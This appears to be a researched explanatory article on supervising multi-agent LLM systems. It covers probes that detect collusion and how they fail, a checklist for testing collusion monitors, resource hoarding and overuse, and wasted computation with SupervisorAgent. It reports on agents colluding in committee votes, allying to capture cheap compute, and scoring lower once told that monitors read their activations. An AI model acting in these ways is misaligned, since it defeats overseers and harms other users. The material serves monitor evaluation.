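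The researchers' safeguards leave a large gap because they can't show whether the probe detects a decision to collude or just the instruction to do so. All four agents receive the same request at the final vote, so the researchers assume that any difference in activations comes from how each agent understands its role. But the colluders' instructions are still in the background text that the model processes. The researchers also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. Neither half had instructions to collude, though, so this check didn't test whether such instructions affect the probe.

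### Agents that refuse to collude

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* was designed to close that gap. In its experiments, groups of three to eight agents, mostly running on Qwen3-14B, decide committee cases or review code. The paper reports a benchmark of 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, but its main committee comparison uses 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent groups, which add up to more than 2,500. The most important innocent groups contain "decliners", agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part.

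The published NARCBench probe couldn't distinguish colluders from decliners, with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. The paper also rebuilt AcMAS from its description, because the original code is not public. The rebuilt version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 76% of agents that coordinated honestly, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction. AcMAS was designed to find agents that someone has tampered with, so it is expected to react to a planted instruction, but a supervisor would be wrong to treat the alarm as proof that the agent obeyed.

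Retrained with decliners and other innocent groups in its training data, the probe separated colluders from decliners perfectly and caught 86% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, it relied mostly on the instruction and the note about refusing. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same public messages again, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With code review and two other models, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction accounts for most of the signal but not all of it.

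Deleting text also gives the probe an input unlike anything in its training, which could lower the score by itself. A second test avoids that problem by using runs in which agents received the instruction but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The retrained probe still flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the agents acted.

This makes the probe less useful to a supervisor that can read the agents' prompts, as most operators with access to activations can, because the supervisor could look for the instruction there. The probe is more useful when the collusive goal reached the agent some other way, for example through a hacked input or training.

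### Scores that depend on the vote

A monitor can also score well just by checking how the agents voted. By the paper's definition, every successful case of collusion contains votes for the target, while honest groups rarely produce any. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. Two LLM judges' scores fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

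The control is to score every attempt, successful or not, before the outcome is known. According to the paper, NARCBench scores its committee runs after the vote. Rose and colleagues' own appendices are inconsistent on this. One describes averaging activations over the three discussion rounds, and another describes reading them at the final recommendation. In either case, they kept only runs in which both colluders voted for the target, so their committee results don't show how well a probe finds failed attempts.

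### When the public messages contain no evidence

Probes often seem to detect collusion much better than monitors that read messages, but the comparison can be unfair. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so even a capable monitor that reads only the discussion would have little to find.

To measure this limit, the researchers had a language model label which option each message supported, and checked a sample of its labels against those of three people. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 5% of attempts. As a control, researchers can make such an estimate before concluding that text monitors read messages poorly.

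The 5% figure, which the paper calls a ceiling, applies only to monitors that use the agents' stated positions. In the same test, a simple word-count classifier caught 20% of attempts and the better LLM judge caught 25%, presumably from tone and phrasing. A monitor that reads the messages could therefore catch more than 5%, though the probe still does better, largely because it has access to the instruction.

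### What the controls leave standing

To look for the decision itself, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and told them that taking part was their own choice. They then trained a "decision probe" to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. Because all the agents had the same prompt, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction. Its AUROC was 0.93, and 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. Even the lower score is well above chance, so the activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision.

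It is still a weak alarm. These are the results on committee attempts before the vote.

| Monitor | Share of attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published NARCBench probe | 7% | 0.76 |
| Better LLM judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Retrained probe, which mostly detects the instruction | 86% | 0.99 |
| Decision probe, best version | 45% | 0.91 |

The basic decision probe caught only 19%. The version that caught 45% was also trained on innocent groups, including agents that were free to coordinate honestly, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. The agents it most often wrongly flagged were honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind. Adding more examples of agents that joined in collusion didn't help. Its precision could also be poor where collusion is rare.

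Probes did better at ranking agents whose collusive goal came from training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from agents that had colluded and another on replies from honest coordinators, then gave both the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents running the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time, while those running the second never did. The retrained probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored 0.991 even on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, so it was using more than the visible discussion.

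But its alarm threshold no longer worked. At the setting that had given 1% false alarms, it flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with the honestly trained copy. The decision probe raised no false alarms there, but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe that caught every collusive group may have detected a writing style the colluders picked up in training rather than their goal. The results are promising evidence that probes can respond to a goal nobody wrote in the prompt, but the probes don't yet work as an alarm.

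The paper suggests that probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't refused. Consistent with this, removing the probe's pattern from the activations of colluding agents reduced their success rate from 41% to 26%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the pattern to agents that had declined didn't make them collude, so the pattern seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it.

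### How to test a claimed collusion monitor

The paper ends with a list of controls for any collusion monitor, whether it reads activations or text. Someone choosing a supervisor for the invented marketplace could apply them in this order:

1. **Score early and count failures.** If sellers discuss prices in messages, have the monitor decide before they post those prices, and include attempts that came to nothing.
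2. **Include agents that refuse.** Give some sellers the instruction to fix prices and have them decline, and let others coordinate for an honest reason. A monitor that flags all of them is detecting the instruction or the private channel.
3. **Delete the instruction and score again.** A large drop means that the monitor relied on it. Run a second monitor on the same shortened text, to check that the deletion alone doesn't ruin every score.
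4. **Give every agent the same prompt and let it choose.** The monitor should score sellers that join above those that refuse.
5. **Try a monitor that ignores content.** In the committee test, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size had an AUROC of 0.88 for colluders against ordinary agents. A costly monitor should do much better than that.
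6. **Check how much evidence the messages contain.** Count the attempts in which no seller wrote anything that favoured the scheme, and compare text monitors with probes separately on those cases.
7. **Test a goal that no prompt mentions.** This requires training a copy of the model, so it is the most expensive step. It matters most for a marketplace that can already read its agents' prompts.
8. **Ask for recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms.** The test needs enough innocent cases to support those rates. With 1,900 innocent groups, 1% is 19 false alarms, and with 3,894, 0.1% is about four.
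9. **Check the threshold on new wording and new work.** When the researchers moved the retrained probe from committees to code review, it still ranked cases almost perfectly, but its 1% false-alarm rate became 2.5%. In the other direction it became 4%. Telling agents that a monitor was reading their activations cut recall from 87% to 71% at a fixed threshold, mostly because all the scores shifted down.

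The list doesn't include a test on collusion that agents develop without instruction or special training, where early results are poor. Rose and colleagues had two agents approve or reject each other's work, although a fault prevented the agents from sending enough of it to check. They counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73, but three of the five methods were no better than chance. The agents' written reasons showed coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rest were deliberate or bad judgement.

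*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested its probe on episodes published with the original study of that setting, and the probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents had discussed their collusion openly. A marketplace operator who installed the probe and stopped reading messages would have missed this collusion.

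## Finding hoarding and overuse of shared resources

Hoarding and overuse show up in allocation records, so a supervisor can look for them without knowing what any agent intended. It still has to choose the right test, because three patterns can leave buyers short of computing hours.

| Pattern | Invented example | What the supervisor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | One buyer reserves 400 hours and leaves 300 idle | How much of its holding each agent uses while others' requests go unmet |
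| Capture of a priority tier | Three buyers take most of the half-price night hours and use all of them | Who gets the cheap or fast hours, compared with who asked for them |
| Overuse | Fifteen buyers each request 80 hours when only 1,000 exist | Total requests compared with capacity |

### Measuring holdings, use and unmet demand

Suppose buyer 1 in the invented marketplace reserves 400 of the day's 1,000 hours and uses 100. The other 14 buyers reserve equal shares of the remaining 600 hours and together use 570. The marketplace turns away requests for another 200 hours.

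| | Buyer 1 | Each of the other 14 | All 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hours reserved | 400 | 42.9 | 1,000 |
| Share held | 40% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Hours used | 100 | 40.7 | 670 |
| Share of holdings used | 25% | 95% | 67% |
| Hours idle | 300 | 2.1 | 330 |

Buyer 1's idle hours would have covered all 200 hours of unmet demand. The other buyers' idle hours add up to only 30, so the supervisor should look at buyer 1 first.

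The concentration index measures how unevenly the buyers share the hours. It is the sum of the buyers' squared percentage shares, and it reaches 10,000 when one buyer holds all the hours. Here it is 40² + 14 × 4.286², or about 1,857. If all 15 buyers held equal shares, it would be about 667.

The index alone cannot establish whether buyers are hoarding. It would still be 1,857 if buyer 1 ran useful jobs on all 400 hours. If 15 buyers each reserved an equal share and used a quarter of it, the index would be only 667, but 750 hours would be idle.

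The index is more useful if the supervisor also calculates it from the hours that buyers use. Calculated this way, it is about 740, close to its value if all buyers had equal shares, so buyer 1's dominance comes almost entirely from hours it does not use. As with bidders, the supervisor should count buyers with the same owner as one. If one company owned seven of the other 14 buyers, it would hold 30% of the hours, and the index by owner would rise to about 2,629.

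### Testing whether a reserve is justified

A buyer whose needs vary will leave hours idle on most days. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 software tasks, found that coding agents' memory use peaked at 15.4 times its average. An agent that always reserved enough memory for such a peak would use only about 6.5% of it on average. Buyer 1's 25% use therefore doesn't show hoarding by itself.

Keeping some idle memory also saves work. Language models store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and reusing them spares the server from repeating the calculation (*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, 2026). In *AgentCgroup*, work such as starting containers and running tools took 56–74% of the time. An agent that kept its stored results during that work would often seem to be holding memory needlessly. However, *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) uses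 the term "token hoarding" for customers who make others wait by holding scarce processor memory.

Past use gives the supervisor a way to test a reserve. Suppose buyer 1 used about 100 hours on 54 of the last 60 days and about 390 on the other six. A rule that compared its 400 hours with its highest past use would clear it, although it needs most of them on only one day in ten. A better rule also considers what the hours are worth. Keeping an extra hour for buyer 1 benefits the marketplace if

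chance that buyer 1 needs it × its value to buyer 1 when needed > its value to another buyer now

If a waiting buyer would gain $9 from an hour, buyer 1 should keep it only if an hour on a busy day is worth more than $90. But buyer 1 pays only the $3 price, so it comes out ahead if that hour is worth more than $30. Between $30 and $90, the reserve benefits buyer 1's owner and harms the marketplace.

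These values are hard to estimate, and buyer 1 has a reason to exaggerate its own. The supervisor doesn't need the values if the busy days are predictable. For example, if every tenth day is busy, buyer 1 can reserve 400 hours for those days and about 100 for the rest. If the busy days are unpredictable, the supervisor can check whether buyer 1 releases hours early enough for someone else to use them.

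### When a few agents capture the cheap hours

Companies already sell access to language models in tiers. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* lists reserved capacity with guaranteed throughput, which Microsoft's Azure and Google offer, and shared standard capacity, which slows down under load. A few agents can take over the best tier while holding only a small share of the whole market.

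Suppose the marketplace sells 200 night hours at half price each night, in ten blocks of 20, and all 15 buyers ask for every block for 30 nights. A lottery would give any three buyers about 60 of the 300 blocks. If buyers 3, 8 and 12 get 240, they hold 80% of the night hours but only 16% of all hours on sale that month. The supervisor therefore has to calculate shares separately for each price tier. It should count only blocks that several buyers wanted, because nobody loses out when a block has only one bidder.

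Huang and colleagues tested this kind of capture with three agents, A, B and C, that shared one graphics processor. Each had to complete a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage as cheaply as possible. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing that stage. The queue began in the order A, B, C, but an agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front.

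In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage, always for C. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished, but B did not. In some logs A wrote that it was making an ally, and in others that it was disrupting competitors at no cost to itself. A also had an innocent reason never to pick B, since B was already next in line. The paper's figures for how often C reciprocated are hard to interpret, because they describe six responses to only four moves by A.

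The researchers counted a run as monopolised if only some of the agents used up all the cheap hours and at least one agent could not finish both stages. The alliance produced that result, but it did not create the shortage. The three jobs needed 30 cheap hours, only 20 were available, and no agent could afford either stage at the high price, so at least one agent could not have finished both stages. If nobody had jumped the queue, all three would have completed their first stage in 18 hours, leaving too few cheap hours for anyone to complete a second. That run would not have counted as monopolised, but no jobs would have been completed, whereas the alliance completed two. The alliance did cost B the $500 it would have earned for a first stage.

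Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopolisation when the move cost $80. But in the pattern they describe, only A finished both stages, so the fee also reduced completed jobs from two to one.

A supervisor can make the same comparison by replaying the queue without the priority moves. In this experiment, the replay would show that access was unfair but total output did not fall. The supervisor should report fairness and output separately because unfair access and lost output require different responses.

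### When everyone asks for too much

To find overuse, a supervisor divides total requests by capacity. A ratio above 1 means that somebody must wait or the system will slow down. The amount of harm depends on the system. When requests to the shared server from the first section total more than 20 units, the server delivers only 400 divided by that total, so it delivers 16 units when agents request 25.

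Huang and colleagues ran that server for five rounds under each of three prompts, with three repetitions. The first prompt prioritized each agent's own output, the second prioritized avoiding overload, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the loss, but overload persisted under all three. The agents received a report on allocations and the slowdown every round, yet some kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. A supervisor that only publishes the total may therefore change little.

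In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a simpler choice, in which three or four agents decided each round whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw how many had made requests in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there wasn't. Otherwise, it lost a point. The study covered 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier.

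With four agents and two units, groups of larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by coin flip would overload it in 31.25% of rounds, because three or more of them make a request in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes. Shared reasoning can explain results like these, since agents that draw the same conclusion from the same history will make requests together.

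The difference between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that capability makes overload worse, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Personality had a large effect. Among groups of three larger models with one unit, cautious agents overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster whose members took part in overloads in about 21% of rounds on average. But every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds had overloads, the average agent would have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds.

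The study's measures for individual agents are more useful to a supervisor. One is the share of rounds in which an agent made a request during an overload. It identifies persistent requesters but doesn't show which agent is at fault, because when three agents ask for two units, all three count as contributors. Another is an agent's longest spell without the resource. Thirty-eight of the 154 agents formed a cautious cluster that made requests in only 20% of rounds and went 73.5 rounds without success on average. A count of unmet requests would largely miss these agents, because they had mostly stopped asking.

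Counting unmet requests can also exaggerate a shortage. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, the agents had no other way to coordinate and wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. A single program can make 108,000 requests an hour at that rate, so the total is a poor measure of how many jobs the agents needed to run. A supervisor should measure unmet demand by counting distinct jobs, and treat the rate of requests as a separate problem.

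Short bursts of use matter as well as daily totals. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 coding agents that started at the same time and used the same model service. Three failed with connection errors, which wasted about 135,000 tokens. *HiveMind* argues that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures. If the invented marketplace fails during a one-minute burst, a supervisor that checks hourly totals could miss the cause.

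### Resources that need time to recover

Some resources shrink when agents take too much and grow back when they take less. The standard test bed for how agents manage such resources is GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original GovSim study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

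In *Theory of Scene* (2026), a shared pool holds up to 100 units, and whatever remains after each round's harvest doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents can each take 10 units a round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the second, third and fourth rounds start with 90, 70 and 30 units, and the agents empty the pool in the fourth. Because all the agents take the same amount, neither the concentration index nor a search for the largest user would give a warning.

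GovSim's measures include survival time, total harvest, inequality and over-usage, which is how often agents take more than their part of what the pool can replace. Later studies changed the rules around the pool:

- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.
- *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write rules, penalise large catches and expel members. In one of its settings, fishing alone cannot support all five agents, so restraint alone would not be enough.
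- *Kant-Q* (2026) trains simple learning agents to settle on one action for everyone. In the fishery, its agents caught 120 tons each over 12 months with no over-usage.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) measured when overuse begins. Four copies of one model each managed a site with spare electricity by day and a shortfall at night. They could cut some of their demand, store energy privately, add to a shared reserve or draw from it. After using its own surplus, each site needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round, or 11 kWh for the group. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity running and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's withdrawals.

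The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. It regrew according to this rule:

growth = regrowth rate × current level × (1 − current level ÷ capacity)

Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied only the regrowth rate in the main comparison, so that peak growth was above, equal to or below the 11 kWh the group needed. They scored each run by its reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. If the reserve ended four rounds at 30, 24, 15 and 0 kWh, the shortfalls would be 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the gap would be 0.425. (The actual calculation also allows for capacity that heavy use wears away.)

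The table gives the average gap over ten runs of 24 rounds.

| Peak growth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy while growth could cover their needs, and depleted it once growth no longer could. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended a round with the reserve effectively empty. At least 93% of the energy that agents had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run.

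The shortage was avoidable. A computed plan that gave all four sites the same fixed rule kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. In the researchers' calculations, even selfish sites could keep it at that level if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but not at 90%. The agents' results looked like those of impatient users, but poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference for the other two models.

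These results suggest that a supervisor could raise an alarm well before the reserve ran out by comparing requests with growth. In the scarcest condition, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times peak growth, depending on the model. The average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7, but runs that emptied it did so on average between rounds 14 and 20. At 1.04 times peak growth, though, ordinary variation could hide the excess for several rounds.

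For each model, every run under scarcity (peak growth of 10.00 kWh) had a larger reserve gap than every run under balance (11.00 kWh). This does not test detection, because the researchers calculated the gap from complete runs and created the difference by changing the reserve, while keeping the agents and prompts the same.

### The missing test of a hoarding detector

No published study appears to have tested how well a supervisor detects hoarding. Huang and colleagues, Mori and Johnson, Anthropic, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues all demonstrated harmful use of a shared resource, but none of their experiments tested a detector for it. GovSim measures how agents behave and gives no recall or false-alarm rate for a monitor.

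The nearest tested tool is *AgentRM* (She, 2026), a scheduler that clears "zombie" agents, which take up a place in the system without doing useful work. In its evaluation, no zombies remained, compared with 29 without the scheduler, and it cut the waste of execution slots by 96%. A hoarder is harder to identify than a zombie because it may be working normally and have a plausible reason for every hour it holds.

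*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) tests a role closer to a supervisor's. Its agents share a resource and elect a leader, who alone sees each agent's true harvest and reports on it to the group. But the leader also harvests, so it has a stake in what it reports, and the other agents can't check its figures. The experiment focuses on the group's survival and total harvest, which don't show whether the reports correctly identified the agents that took too much.

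A proper test would mix known hoarders with honest agents that resemble them, such as buyers with rare busy days and buyers that use a large reservation in full. Simple rules could fail this test. A supervisor that flagged any buyer using less than half its hours while others waited would catch buyer 1, but it would also flag the buyer from the first section that holds 120 hours a day for a Friday job. That buyer uses a third of its hours from Monday to Thursday and 46% over the working week, so it would still be flagged if the supervisor averaged over the week.

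## Finding wasted work and correcting it

Efficiency is the value a group achieves divided by the value it could have achieved with the same resources. On the day buyer 1 left a large reservation idle, the buyers in the invented marketplace used 670 of the 1,000 hours and could have used 200 more. If every hour has the same value, efficiency was 670 ÷ 870, or 77%. The other 130 idle hours don't lower it because nobody wanted them.

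Hours used are only a rough measure of value. If 70 of the 670 hours repeated jobs that another buyer had already finished, the achieved value is 600 hours out of an attainable 800, a ratio of 75%.

A poor comparison can distort the estimate of what was attainable. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws together and compared them with agents that worked separately. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the folders Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Within those folders, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient.

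### Signs of waste in a work record

When nobody can estimate the attainable value, a supervisor can still look for work that added nothing.

| Sign | Invented example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated task | Buyers 7 and 11 run the same job | The second run checks the first |
| Loop | Buyer 2 sends the same search five times | The results change between searches |
| Overlong message | Buyer 6 forwards a 40-page log to report one number | The recipient needs the rest of the log |
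| Abandoned work | Buyer 9 stops a job after 30 of its 40 hours | Finishing would have wasted ten more |
| Costly task passed around | Three buyers in turn hand on a 60-hour clean-up job | Each handoff reaches a better-suited agent |

In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge model labels an agent's tool call redundant if the agent could have left it out or merged it with a neighbouring call. *TraceLite* (2026) finds related waste in coding agents' records, which repeat old content and retain material the agents no longer need. For example, files that an agent read to locate a bug may be of little use once it has edited the code. Both papers study single agents, so a supervisor would also have to compare different agents' records to find work that two agents repeated.

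Simple rules can catch some of these signs while the agents are still working. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on a system with an orchestrator, a search agent and an agent that ran code. The rules raised a warning when, for example, the agents repeated an action, alternated between the same actions, stopped finding new facts or kept getting errors. The system attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps and tools such as web search. It produced a usable answer to 98 and failed on 67.

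Warnings appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs, and on average 58.1% of the tokens in those 56 runs came after the first warning. Stopping every run at its first warning would have saved those tokens, but it would also have ended 27 runs that went on to produce a usable answer. In one run, three attempts to execute code failed before the agents reached a well-supported answer. The warnings therefore predicted failure with 84% recall, 67% precision and a 28% false-alarm rate.

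Li and colleagues recommend redirecting agents after a warning instead of stopping them automatically. When they tried this on ten questions, agents used 30.4% of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 63.8% without redirection. However, the 30.4% figure comes from a single failed run.

The paper also defines a wasted-computation ratio, the share of total cost that goes to runs without a usable answer. It is easier to calculate than efficiency, but it ignores waste within successful runs and counts wrong answers as successes. Only 12 of the 30 usable answers checked in the paper were correct.

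### Tasks done twice and tasks nobody takes

Dividing work beforehand doesn't reliably prevent duplication. Huang and colleagues had one agent split a market-research report for a coffee shop among three workers, who each wrote their part without seeing the others'. A language model then scored the overlap from 1 to 10, and all 18 trials had some.

Overlap was worse when the workers could also read the user's original request. It was especially high, with scores of 6, 7 and 8, in a version where the agent in charge gave work to all three workers although two would have been enough. A supervisor could flag this before the work starts by comparing the assignments. But some repetition is normal in a report, so the supervisor should check whether the workers did the same research as well as whether their texts are similar.

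Agents that choose their own projects can duplicate work too. When Anthropic asked a group to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

The opposite problem occurs when every agent avoids a necessary task. Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to divide three steps of a project, each with a reward and a required amount of time. The project succeeded only if each step had exactly one agent. In the hardest version, one step earned 5 points for 4 units of time and the other two earned 1 point for the same time. All three runs failed, although the prompt included a warning that leaving a step unassigned would make the whole system fail. The agents put off claiming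 the low-reward steps, hoping another agent would take them.

Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the prompts had given the agents a reward-seeking personality. Still, the result suggests a simple check in which a supervisor lists the necessary tasks and flags any that remain unclaimed while agents compete for others. It should do this early, because a task that no agent attempts leaves no failure in the record.

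### Merged code from agents that barely collaborate

A high completion rate can hide poor teamwork. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests. A pull request takes effect only when someone merges it, so an unmerged one is often wasted work.

The share of requests that agents merged fell as the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, and it fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and agents using Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

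Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Anthropic detected this with a second measure, code sharing, which is the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight given to files the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.32. An agent that never shares a file scores zero, however many of its requests are merged. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

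Low code sharing isn't always a fault, since keeping to separate files is sensible when a project divides cleanly. Neither measure shows whether the finished product is good. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. A supervisor should also test the product, for example by checking whether a new player can finish the first task.

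### When SupervisorAgent steps in

SupervisorAgent, introduced in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), corrects waste while the agents are working. It watches interactions between agents, between an agent and a tool, and between an agent and its memory. An error in any of these can spread to the rest of the group.

Having a language model read every step would use up much of the saving, so a filter with fixed rules determines when to call it. For GAIA, the filter applies the following rules in order.

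| Trigger | Rule | What SupervisorAgent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tool or program reports a failure | Give advice, correct the result or start a verification agent |
| Possible inefficiency | Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve the behaviour or give advice |
| Overlong result | More than 3,000 characters | Replace the result with a shorter version |

SupervisorAgent also condenses a subagent's final report before the managing agent reads it. When called by the filter, SupervisorAgent receives the overall task, the agent's own task and recent actions, and a summary of the latest step. To judge inefficiency, it also receives the history of all the agents.

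The option to approve is useful because repetition is sometimes the right method, such as when an agent pages through a long table to collect every row. Advice adds a hint to the original result, while a correction replaces the result. SupervisorAgent can give advice at most twice per subtask, to avoid getting stuck in a loop with an agent that ignores it. The verification agent can look up facts or debug code, which is close to doing the agents' work for them, so some of the benefit may come from having an extra worker.

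None of the triggers compares one agent's work with another's. If buyers 7 and 11 ran the same job without producing errors or long results, SupervisorAgent could detect the duplication only at a routine check. The loop rule would also miss an agent that alternates between two searches, a pattern that Li and colleagues' rules are designed to catch.

### What SupervisorAgent saved

Lin and colleagues ran Smolagent, an open-source agent framework, on GAIA with GPT-4.1, with and without SupervisorAgent. The token figures include the tokens SupervisorAgent used.

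| GAIA questions | Correct without supervisor | Correct with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 33 of 53 | 33 of 53 | −13% |
| Level 2 | 46 of 86 | 44 of 86 | −35% |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 5 of 26 | 7 of 26 | −29% |
| All | 84 of 165 | 84 of 165 | −30% |

Accuracy on Level 2, where the token saving was largest, fell from 53.5% to 51.2%. That is a difference of two questions and could easily be chance, but accuracy on Level 2 was also slightly lower when the agents had two or three attempts at each question. SupervisorAgent therefore saved tokens without reducing accuracy on GAIA as a whole, but it remains uncertain whether it did so on Level 2.

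The paper also reports that the variance in token use on Level 2 fell by 63%, which it presents as a gain in consistency. Most of that drop follows from the lower average. If every question had used 35% fewer tokens, the variance would have fallen by about 57%. Relative to the average, the typical spread shrank by only about 7%.

On five other benchmarks, run with the smaller Qwen3-32B model, token use fell by about 6% to 24%. Scores rose on two mathematics tests and one programming test, but fell by just over one point on another programming test and on a reading test. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to shortening results too much. Page structure and signs that a text had been cut off helped the agents decide what to do next, even though they looked like clutter. A marketplace that lets a supervisor rewrite results should keep the originals to recover lost details and preserve evidence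 for collusion checks.

The researchers then removed each kind of help in turn and ran GAIA again.

| Version | Correct of 165 | Token saving | Seconds per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No supervisor | 84 | None | 234 |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 84 | 30% | 321 |
| Without error correction | 79 | 33% | 281 |
| Without advice on inefficiency | 80 | 31% | 272 |
| Without shortening results | 82 | 16% | 236 |

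Shortening results produced about half of the token savings and nearly all of the delay. Advice on inefficiency, which is closest to what this section describes, saved no tokens overall. It may have improved accuracy, but a difference of four questions is weak evidence.

One of the paper's examples also makes the advice look more effective than it was. The agents had to find which meat a dog-harness maker mentioned in a story on its website. The unsupervised agents paged through a site, searched its archives and gave up. The supervised agents received advice to search by date and found the answer, bacon. But the unsupervised agents had been searching the wrong company's site, so paging was not their main problem.

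A supervisor can also save tokens on a task that didn't need a group of agents. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the unsupervised agents used about 111,000 tokens per problem and solved 85.7%, while a single call to the same model used about 270 tokens and solved 80.1%. SupervisorAgent reduced the group's token use by only 7%, far less than the marketplace could save by sending easy jobs to one agent.

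### Charging for the supervisor

A fair account of the saving includes what the supervisor itself uses:

net saving = (agents' use before − agents' use after − supervisor's use) ÷ agents' use before

Suppose supervision cuts the agents' use in the invented marketplace from 1,000,000 tokens to 700,000, and the supervisor uses 80,000. The net saving is 220,000 tokens, or 22%, rather than the 30% shown in the agents' records alone. If each supervisor token costs three times as much as an agent token, the supervisor's 80,000 count as 240,000 and the net saving falls to 6%.

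The account should also include any change in results. If the agents complete 100 jobs without the supervisor and 95 with it, token use per job falls 18%, from 10,000 to about 8,200. If they complete fewer than 78 with it, each job uses more tokens than before.

On GAIA Level 2, SupervisorAgent reduced the agents' token use by 45%. When Lin and colleagues included the supervisor's own tokens, the reduction was 35%. Per correct answer, it was 32%. The supervisor may use more tokens with weaker agents, because their frequent errors trigger it more often.

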